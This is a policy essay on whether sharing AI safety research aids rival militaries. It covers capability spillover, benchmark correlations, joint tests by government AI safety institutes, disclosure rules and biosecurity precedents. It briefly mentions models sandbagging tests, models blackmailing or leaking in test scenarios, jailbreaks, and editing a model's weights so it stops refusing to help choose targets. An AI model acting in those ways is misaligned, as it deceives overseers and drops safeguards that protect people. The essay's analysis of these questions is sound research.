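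*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work on induction heads also directly influenced Mamba, a later state space design. RAND points out that such systems are no safer than others, but are easier to build for developers with few resources, including Chinese developers who can't buy the most advanced chips because of American export controls. Militaries have a further reason to want efficient models, since a ship or vehicle may have to run one without a connection to a data centre.

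These cases are unusual. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis showing that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit them with changing how models are trained, designed or evaluated. They also report that simpler methods, such as better prompts, often control a model's behaviour better than interpretability does. But a government may care less about the average paper than about the rare one that makes every later model cheaper, and nobody can reliably identify that paper in advance.

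The online discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers which kinds of work to publish, given the concern that findings could increase capabilities. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by whether anyone can act on it, and they count better performance as a success alongside better safety, where others see a "dual use" problem. If researchers adopt that standard, capability spillovers will probably become more common, because some researchers will be looking for them.

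Interpretability could also help armed forces without changing how anyone designs models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists unanswered questions, including how to elicit more of a model's ability, how to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and whether interpretability can help verify what computer chips are being used for. A defence ministry would be interested in all three. Verifying chip use could also help it check whether a rival is complying with an agreement, a military benefit that most governments would welcome.

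Another technique is to locate the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour and change them without retraining the whole model. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a way to remove unsafe behaviour, though they say it isn't yet fully practical. An army might use it to stop a civilian model from refusing to help choose targets. Most such methods require access to the model's weights, so the army would usually need an open-weight model or one whose developer had handed over the weights.

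### Training models to follow instructions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way whoever rates the answers. According to RAND, the method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. An army could have its own officers rate the answers, which would make the model better at following military instructions, just as training on other people's ratings makes a civilian model better at following a customer's.

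Alignment training also teaches models to refuse some requests, which can make them less useful to an army. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to help with weapons. A weapons designer could apply the same training method to different examples, but would have little use for the original ones, except perhaps as a guide to what the model won't do. So when governments share alignment research, the data on what people prefer may carry less military risk than the method, although the data looks more sensitive.

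Better instruction-following is hard to separate from greater general ability. People tend to prefer answers from a more capable assistant, so training on their preferences can reward both. This is a problem for any government that hopes to share the safety part of alignment research and withhold the rest. Researchers have tried to measure how closely the two kinds of improvement are connected.

### How much capability spills over?

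*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest measurement. The title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. The study covers 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gives each model one capabilities score, calculated from 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation among chat models.

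They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. The table shows some of Ren and colleagues' results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
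|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
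| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cyber security | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |

For comparison, the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The first four tests in the table therefore correlate with general capability at least as strongly as capability tests typically correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability.

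A company that trains a larger model on more data will usually raise its capabilities score and its TruthfulQA score together, even if it employs no safety researchers, so these results don't show that safety research makes models more capable. They do suggest where a spillover is likely. A team that sets out to raise a TruthfulQA score may well do it by making the model more accurate in general, while a team that works on calibration can succeed without doing so. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their figures can't settle the argument about induction heads.

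WMDP, in the last row of the table, tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and a model with more of this knowledge gets a lower safety score. The correlations for the biological and chemical parts were also below −80%, which means that models that were better at ordinary mathematics and reading almost always knew more about weapons too. If safety research makes a model more capable in general, some of the gain will probably be in areas useful to a weapons programme.

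More recent tests have mostly found a weaker connection between capability and safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose harmful actions when they have the chance, safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular ranking of general ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared 10 models in 10 languages. Attacks succeeded less often on models that scored higher on a knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.47. Most of this correlation came from differences between the models' averages and between the languages' averages. Removing those differences brought it to −0.03.

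Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, combining two knowledge tests into one score and comparing it with the models' behaviour. Models with higher scores tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). The score had almost no relationship with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When the team added newer models, for a total of up to 41, the correlation was −0.16 for the fictional scenarios and 0.34 for jailbreak resistance. The samples are too small to show whether the relationships really changed.

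These studies probably differ in large part because they measure different things. A test of whether a model knows that an action is wrong is partly a knowledge test, while a test of whether it does the action anyway is mostly not. Ren and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their ethics benchmarks. The scoring method can matter as much as the subject. Wang and colleagues used a benchmark in which models read records of an agent's actions and say whether they were unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.16 with the same test. A government can't tell from a benchmark's name whether work on it is likely to make models more capable.

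Safety research can also have military value even when its correlation with general capability is low. Resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with general capability, so work on it should cause little spillover, but a list of successful jailbreaks still helps an attacker. Some researchers also worry about spillover from work that has no safety benchmark. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, one respondent feared that research on predicting new AI capabilities could lead to dual-use advances that cancel out its safety benefits.

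The evidence that safety research has made AI more capable comes from individual cases. Zhuo and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks before and after training, so the improvement clearly came from the training. Fu and colleagues described how exercises from interpretability research led to their design. Nobody has estimated how much safety research as a whole has added to what AI can do.

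### Safer systems, bolder use

In a commentary, RAND argues that sharing safety research could help a rival's military even if the research has no capability spillover and doesn't list weaknesses. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. Armed forces are cautious about systems they can't trust, so they are more likely to use a model in important roles if it is more reliable and controllable. As a precedent, RAND notes that American officials withheld nuclear safety locks from Pakistan, partly because they feared the locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

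RAND expects three kinds of harm to American interests if this happened in China. China would become a stronger competitor. Its army might deploy AI systems that were slightly safer but still unreliable, and one could set off a crisis. A large accident could also have effects beyond China's borders.

The second of these harms depends on how much the army changes its behaviour. If shared research halves the chance that a system will fail on any one mission, and the army then uses the system on three times as many missions, the expected number of failures rises by half. If the army was going to use the system just as much anyway, the same research halves the expected number of failures. RAND doesn't estimate how strongly any army would respond, and the response probably varies. A military that is waiting for proof of reliability before it buys a system would respond a lot. One that has decided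 it must not fall behind might hardly respond at all, in which case its rivals would benefit from making its systems safer.

One objection to RAND's argument is that China's highly skilled researchers will find most of the same results eventually, so secrecy would only delay them. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but answers that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress at the leading companies speeds up.

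Recent progress gives some support to this answer. For example, the best success rate on the CyberGym software-flaw tasks more than tripled in about a year. When models improve this quickly, an army with the newest techniques could have noticeably better tools than one six months behind.

But a lead of months exists only while the research is secret, and much safety research is public. Fu and colleagues published their code, as did Zhuo and colleagues. A government gains nothing by keeping such work out of an official exchange with China, because Chinese researchers can already download it. RAND's answer is strongest for unpublished material, such as private test tasks and the techniques that companies use on their newest models. Withholding a safety technique is also risky, because a rival may spend those months running AI systems that the technique would have made less likely to fail.

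RAND concludes that it is safer to discuss non-technical subjects. It suggests frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern, and the experience of setting up a safety institute. The United States could also learn from these talks. In January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme should work.

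This advice mostly agrees with Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, which rank protocols lowest on every risk. The two differ on verification, a technical subject that Bucknall and colleagues also consider suitable for cooperation between rivals. RAND's preference for non-technical exchange would exclude much of that work, even though an agreement on military or civil AI may be of little use if neither side can check the other's compliance. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical talks could also have the seatbelt effect, since an army that learns to manage the risks of AI may become more willing to use it.

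## What do government AI safety institutes share, and what do they hold back?

Safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union exchange research through a network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By July 2026 the members had tested AI models together three times and finished their first guide to good testing practice. None of the tests was about weapons, although the documents describing the network contain no rule against such tests.

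### A network without a military clause

The network grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in May 2024. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, expected the statement to help institutes share expertise, datasets and infrastructure. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the network's founding members, and Kenya took the remaining place.

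China did not sign the Seoul statement and was still not a member of the network in July 2026. Chinese researchers can read what the network publishes and download the same testing software, but they don't take part in the meetings where members go through preliminary results. Scientists from some governments outside the network attended the launch, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses the US institute, didn't name those governments.

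NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the network's launch lists three urgent subjects: AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. It does not limit the network to civil AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced a new name for the network in December 2025, does not do so either, and nor does UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

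The network's civil-only scope is therefore a matter of practice. One advantage over the UN resolution is that members don't have to argue about what "military purposes" means before starting a test. But a member that passed the network's methods to its armed forces would break no promise in any of these documents. The network mainly restricts who can take part, and most of its members are treaty allies of the United States, whereas the UN restricts the subject of its Panel's work and lets anyone read the results.

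The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", and the network's purpose has narrowed too. In 2024 its members planned to pursue safety research in general, among other things. By February 2026, UK AISI described the network as refocused on the science behind AI evaluation. The United States was the first chair, and Britain now coordinates the work. NIST (2026) has promised that CAISI, the renamed American institute, will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

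Narrowing the purpose of the work doesn't make it less useful to militaries. A reliable method for measuring what a model can do also works on a military model. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to the network's first joint research agenda, on AI-generated content. NIST gave child abuse imagery, fraud and impersonation as the reasons for it, but an intelligence officer would want the same detection tools to decide whether a battlefield video is real.

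### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that the first two tests were probably too easy to separate good models from each other. They used them anyway to learn how to test together.

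For the mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, while Singapore's first result was 89.9%. To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The gap arose mostly because the teams' programs extracted the final answer in different ways and the teams set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams corrected for this, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. The British result was 94.8%.

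The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes something up. For this test, the teams deliberately prepared the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, which brought the score to 82.7.

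The American institute also ran the general-knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, even when the question was not. Members suggested that native speakers could help make the test more balanced.

Using harmless material, such as school mathematics problems, kept dangerous facts out of the exchange, but the skill of testing is the same for any subject. The reading test showed that a team that works harder on its instructions gets more out of the same model. An institute that doesn't learn this will underestimate how much a model could help a terrorist. A defence laboratory has to learn the same lesson when choosing a model for its own weapons designers.

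The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is not listed for this exercise or the third, so it stayed out of the network's joint tests after the pilot.

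The network published the third exercise, on AI agents, at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, as the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The cyber part used public hacking puzzles and open models. The larger part, led by Singapore, was about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues assembled 158 tasks, half on each subject, and ran them in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user openly asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request is innocent but carelessly worded, as when a user asks the agent to post some messages from a file and one of them contains a password.

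The agents worked with tools that simulated actions such as sending an email without carrying them out. This made the test less realistic but meant that nobody could lose money. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then judged this themselves, so that the institutes could see how far AI judges can replace human ones. The second exercise had used only one AI judge. Translation was unexpectedly difficult because the institutes had to decide which parts of a tool's code should change with the language.

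Seah and colleagues don't name the models in the fraud and leak tests, describing one agent only as a larger, closed model and the other as a smaller, open one. The pilot had named Llama, but it measured skills that developers are happy to advertise. Anonymity spares the developers embarrassment and keeps fraudsters from learning which assistant is easiest to fool, but it also keeps banks and armies from learning which one to avoid.

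None of the three exercises covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although testing for these dangers is one of the main reasons safety institutes exist. The obvious explanation is caution. Such tests contain sensitive national-security information, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and it could leak from any of the network's ten members. The network also had less need for these tests because its aim was to compare methods. The institutes found the problem with answer extraction using school mathematics, which revealed it as easily as questions about nerve agents would have.

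Partners who have only practised on tests with simple answers may still disagree about how to score the most important tests. A question about a pathogen may have a correct answer that only a few specialists recognise, and a laboratory task can take weeks to check.

### What the institutes publish

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is the fullest statement of what an institute should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote it for ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, as part of the network's series on good practice. ISED wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to explain what a test is for, how it works, which version of the model they used and with what settings, and what ties they have to the company that built it.

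Institutes should also report how uncertain the result is. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on a similar set could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. If defence ministries read the results, they could mistake a chance difference between an American and a Chinese model for a lead.

ISED would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, because a detailed question with its correct answer can amount to instructions. It would withhold jailbreak methods from the public for the same reason. It would also withhold a large part of any test set, even a harmless one, so that developers can't train on it. This also keeps those tasks away from foreign armies.

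An evaluator can withhold the dangerous data and instead publish how specialists wrote and checked the questions, some general facts about the set, and perhaps a few invented examples. A reader could then see that a biology test had, say, 200 questions about laboratory work, that two experts had to agree on each answer, and that the questions resembled a harmless sample. The reader could judge from this whether the test was serious, but couldn't repeat it, and so would have to trust the institute's score. In 2024 the network's members agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other qualities, but for the most dangerous subjects outsiders can have only some transparency and very little reproducibility.

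How much an evaluator reveals should depend on the audience. ISED distinguishes between the public, the model's developers and trusted bodies, such as the network's members. Trusted bodies could receive jailbreak methods over a secure connection. Dangerous test data could go to carefully vetted recipients who need it "for legitimate purposes".

Nearly every government considers national defence a legitimate purpose, and ISED neither includes nor excludes it. To receive jailbreak methods under ISED's advice, a recipient needs an established role in making models safer in the public interest, and a defence ministry's own red team could claim to have one. The advice is aimed at criminals and careless publication. It would stop a foreign army from downloading the material, but it wouldn't clearly stop a friendly government from passing the material to its own army.

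British practice looks much the same. UK AISI lets anyone download Inspect and publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and an engineering guide, but it kept some of its Kimi K3 tasks private. It has presented the Canadian advice approvingly, as a case for combining maximum transparency with "selective disclosure".

The network's own guide, finished in 2026, advises outside evaluators on elicitation, which is harder to classify as something to share or hold back. General advice on elicitation improves every test, and the pilot showed how much worse results are without it. But the specific instructions that get a model to write a working attack fall under the test methods that ISED would keep from the public.

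### What institutes keep for closer partners

Institutes don't share everything, even with trusted partners. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way for these two institutes, the best informed, to decide what to share. They would ask whether a piece of information contains a company's secrets, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, they would share it with the whole network. Otherwise, they would hold it back for now or give it only to a close ally. In unclear cases, the decision would depend on domestic priorities.

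The question about company secrets matters because an institute without legal power to demand a model depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer whose test results reach a competitor will be less willing to cooperate next time. The institutes therefore have no right to share some of what they hold back, and a treaty between governments wouldn't change that unless it also gave them a right to the information.

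The network's record fits Thurnherr's proposal fairly well.

| Material | Thurnherr's advice for the network | What institutes have done |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Share by default | Used Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot together in the pilot |
| Testing standards | Share by default | Published a joint guide in 2026 |
| Detailed test methods | Decide case by case | Exchanged code and transcripts for the mathematics test |
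| Results for released models | Decide case by case | Published the pilot's scores for Llama |
| Access to unreleased models | Keep from the network, perhaps share with an ally | Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release |

The proposal is one researcher's reasoning from early 2025, and Thurnherr expected it to need frequent changes as the network developed. Its categories are also broad. "Detailed test methods" includes both the code for a mathematics test, which three institutes readily exchanged, and the code for a nerve-agent test, which none of them would send to nine partners.

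She also warns against sharing too much because institutes that all adopt the same method may all make the same mistake, so some duplication is useful. The pilot supports her argument. Singapore's low score on the mathematics test looked suspicious only because two other teams had run the test in their own way.

Neither of Thurnherr's questions depends on whether information is civil or military. An agreed definition of an AI incident would pass both even if a defence ministry had written it, while a civilian university's instructions for getting a model to explain how to culture a virus would fail. ISED sorts material in much the same way, by the harm it could do and the recipient's need for it. The institutes have a workable system for deciding what to share, but it doesn't follow the UN resolution's division between civil and military AI. It probably protects the public better, because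 much dangerous material is civil. It does less to reassure a government that worries about a partner's army, because it allows harmless-looking methods to be shared.

### Civil institutes and their defence partners

On the day the network was launched, the US institute also announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which covers very different subjects. It coordinates research and tests on nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The safety institute chairs the taskforce,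 and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The members lend the taskforce experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. One of the taskforce's stated aims is to keep the United States ahead in AI. In the same month, the American institute was comparing mathematics scores with Britain and Singapore and preparing to study weapons with the US military.

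Civilian institutes have good reason to work with government weapons experts. Checking whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device is correct requires someone who knows the right answer, and most people who know it work for governments under strict secrecy rules. Without their help, an institute would have to guess. But tests that draw on secret knowledge are much harder to share, so working more closely with these experts improves an institute's tests of the worst dangers while reducing the number of partners it can show them to.

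The US institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its national-security work kept growing. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part.

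This makes "civil" an ambiguous description of CAISI. It is a civil institution because it belongs to the Commerce Department, but its work is only partly civil, since the taskforce it chairs explicitly studies military capabilities. Its exchanges with the whole network have so far covered only civil subjects, namely school mathematics, reading and languages.

The difference matters when a partner wants to restrict who receives its research. Suppose the South Korean institute finds a jailbreak that works on several models and wants to warn other institutes but not foreign armed forces. CAISI would qualify as a recipient because it is a civilian body in a civilian department, but the Koreans still couldn't tell whether an NSA analyst would see the jailbreak a week later. NIST's description of the taskforce contains no rule admitting or excluding material from foreign partners. A partner that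 wants to keep its research from foreign armed forces would have to obtain a specific promise.

The NSA has its own experts, who would probably find most jailbreaks without Korean help, and a defender of the American arrangement could point to this. The NSA is less able to do without foreign help on tests in languages that few American specialists speak, and the smaller members contribute most of those tests.

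Britain's institute has also changed its name, from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in the network's pilot report of November 2024 to the AI Security Institute in UK government usage by December 2025. The new name doesn't show who the institute works for, and the institute went on leading joint work on harmless subjects. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 is better evidence of who it works for, because it reserves sensitive reports for Five Eyes intelligence channels.

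Four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes: Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They can discuss evaluation methods with all the other members and switch to an intelligence channel when a result becomes sensitive. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union are not part of that channel, though they may have other arrangements with individual members. The most sensitive findings can therefore be shared between intelligence partners but not between all the civil institutes. A military exclusion written for the network would not cover what the intelligence partners share.

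### When an institute stops publishing

Partners outside the closed channels depend on what institutes publish, and in 2026 the United States began publishing less. In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Publication didn't stop completely, since CAISI and UK AISI released an assessment of Kimi K3 in July. That report was mainly about Kimi K3, a Chinese model, though it gave average results for American ones.

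In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not released the testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

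ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that by November the American institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

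These changes seem inconsistent with the network's guidance, since the United States is publishing fewer of its own evaluations even though it has helped to set the international standard for publishing them. The Canadian text on transparency recommends a CAISI template for reporting test results, and the network wrote its first guide to complement an American one.

Governments may have non-military reasons for this kind of secrecy, such as protecting their companies, avoiding public alarm or keeping control of an awkward subject. Reports about the June order describe a wider dispute in Washington over who should assess powerful models. Whatever the motive, a partner such as Kenya can still use Inspect and follow the joint guide, but it is less likely to learn how the most capable American models behaved in tests. To find out, it has to get access to the models and run the tests itself, or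 ask a government that already has the results.

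## What does biosecurity show about sharing dangerous findings?

Biologists dealt with useful but dangerous research long before AI developers did. The main agreement between governments on the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It built on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Countries that join the BWC also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons.

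### A line drawn by purpose

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, without listing specific germs. An army can therefore grow a small amount of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine for its soldiers. A civilian company that grew tonnes of them for a customer who wanted to spray them over a city would be making a weapon, even if no military was involved.

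A military exclusion like those in AI agreements could reverse both results, barring the vaccine test because it is army work and allowing the company's work because the company is a civilian business. The BWC's standard is closer to the second meaning of dual-use, which concerns protection and harm. Applied to AI, it would let governments share a program that schedules an army's lorry repairs. It would also permit testing whether a model helps novices produce a pathogen, but perhaps only in as much detail as protecting the public requires.

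In biology, the quantity of a substance helps to reveal its purpose. If a laboratory needs a flask of bacteria for vaccine tests but keeps a thousand-litre tank, there is reason to suspect another use. Quantity gives no such clue for an AI result, because anyone with one copy of an attack tool can make a thousand more at no cost. The level of detail is probably the nearest substitute. Warning the public about a model requires only its test score, not a full record of its successful answers.

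The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining. An AI agreement that restricted research by its purpose would start from a weaker position. BWC members that want biological weapons have to hide the work because the treaty bans them, whereas military AI is legal and UN resolution 79/239 encourages armies to use it responsibly. A partner could openly give a shared cyber test to its army and believe it had done nothing wrong. Governments would first have to agree on which military uses they reject, and they have been trying to do that for autonomous weapons alone since 2017.

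### The duty not to help and the promise to share

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bars each member from transferring banned agents, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever". It also bars members from assisting a state, a group of states or an international organisation "in any way" to make or acquire them. The ban on transfers concerns physical things, but the ban on assistance is broad enough to cover advice and data, so a government that sent a useful file to a foreign weapons programme would violate it.

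Under Article X, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and they have a right to take part in it. This conflicts with Article III whenever the same item can be used for both peaceful purposes and weapons. For example, a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce either vaccines or the ingredients of a weapon. A government can cite Article III when it refuses to sell one to a country it distrusts, and that country can cite Article X to object.

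The best-known subject of this dispute is the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on pathogens, chemicals and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Members see the controls as a way to meet their duty under Article III. Critics, many of them in developing countries outside the group, object that a group of mostly wealthy states decides what everyone else may buy, in spite of Article X.

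The argument helped delay the most ambitious attempt to strengthen the convention. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol that would have created an international organisation with inspectors. An encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that they struggled to agree on export controls and on how far inspectors' visits should go, and that by early 2001 they still disagreed widely on many parts of the draft. The talks collapsed that year.

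A conference of the members tried again in 2022 and set up a working group on seven topics, including cooperation under Article X and developments in science and technology, according to Richard Guthrie's daily report *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The conference had encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group was still negotiating in August 2026. By then delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft text, at least provisionally, according to Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026).

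Transfers were among the subjects still unsettled. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted, and one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open. They made more progress on what future talks about verification might cover, partly by borrowing language from Article I. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

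The group's mandate ends after five more working days in December 2026. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to act and said AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. He noted that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

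Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better. In his report for CBW Events, Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science body against a cooperation mechanism. The network of AI safety institutes already has this advantage. Its founding documents give outsiders no right to its research, so its members can refuse a request without breaking a treaty. But Article X also gave countries without advanced laboratories a reason to join the BWC. If a wider AI agreement asked such countries to accept limits, they would probably demand something in return there too, and then complain about every refusal.

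Export controls on fermenters work, to the extent they do, because fermenters have to be shipped. A group of governments that tried to control AI safety findings this way could hold back unpublished files, but customs officers can't stop a download. Such controls would suit the computer chips that run AI models better than findings about the models.

### A flaw that researchers kept secret until they had a fix

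A study published in *Science* in October 2025 is a closer parallel to an AI safety finding, because the dangerous thing it produced was information. Scientists can order the DNA that encodes a particular protein from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers screen each order with software that mostly looks for similarity to the sequences of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. But AI design tools can now propose a protein whose sequence is quite different from a toxin's, but which might still fold into a similar shape and do the same job.

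Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such redesigned proteins would get past the software. They used openly available AI tools to create variants of proteins of concern and submitted the corresponding DNA sequences to several screening programs, which did not detect them reliably. The team then worked with four DNA companies to develop patches. *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's summary of the research, reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

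The team ran the study on computers, so the results show that dangerous designs could pass the screening but not that the proteins would have been toxic. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that a later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and evades the patched software. In their own follow-up, they tested four patched tools against harder disguises. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two performed better. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles.

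The team delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer. They copied this practice from computer security, where people who find an unknown flaw often keep it quiet until a fix is available. The project began in late 2023, as preparation for a workshop, and the team spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others.

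An AI safety institute that finds a new jailbreak can do something similar by telling the developers first. The comparison works well for models that companies run on their own servers, but poorly for open models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have downloaded. An AI developer also often needs examples of the attack itself to train a model to resist it, whereas a DNA supplier can install better screening software without seeing the designs that defeated the old version.

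Flaws in DNA screening also tend to affect several tools at once. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, attributes this to changes in biological understanding and problems in the public data the tools use. Warning only one supplier therefore leaves the others exposed. Excluding foreign suppliers would put everyone at risk, because a criminal could order from any company that had not been warned. Jailbreaks that work on many AI models similarly give a government a reason to share a defence even with a rival. It has less reason to share the attack, although attack and defence are harder to separate in AI.

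### Access in tiers

Once the patches were in use, the team had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, and others feared that the methods would guide an attacker.

The solution was managed access, giving sensitive material only to vetted recipients and on stated conditions. *Science* published the paper, while the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. According to Microsoft, researchers requesting access state their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Before receiving anything, approved researchers sign an agreement that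 includes a promise of confidentiality.

The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to technical data to the most important software. A researcher who wants to check a statistic may need only a low tier, and the committee can grant that without releasing the rest. The agreement with IBBIS allows for declassification when the risk falls, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. When Wittmann and colleagues published their follow-up in July 2026, they put its sensitive data under IBBIS's control as well.

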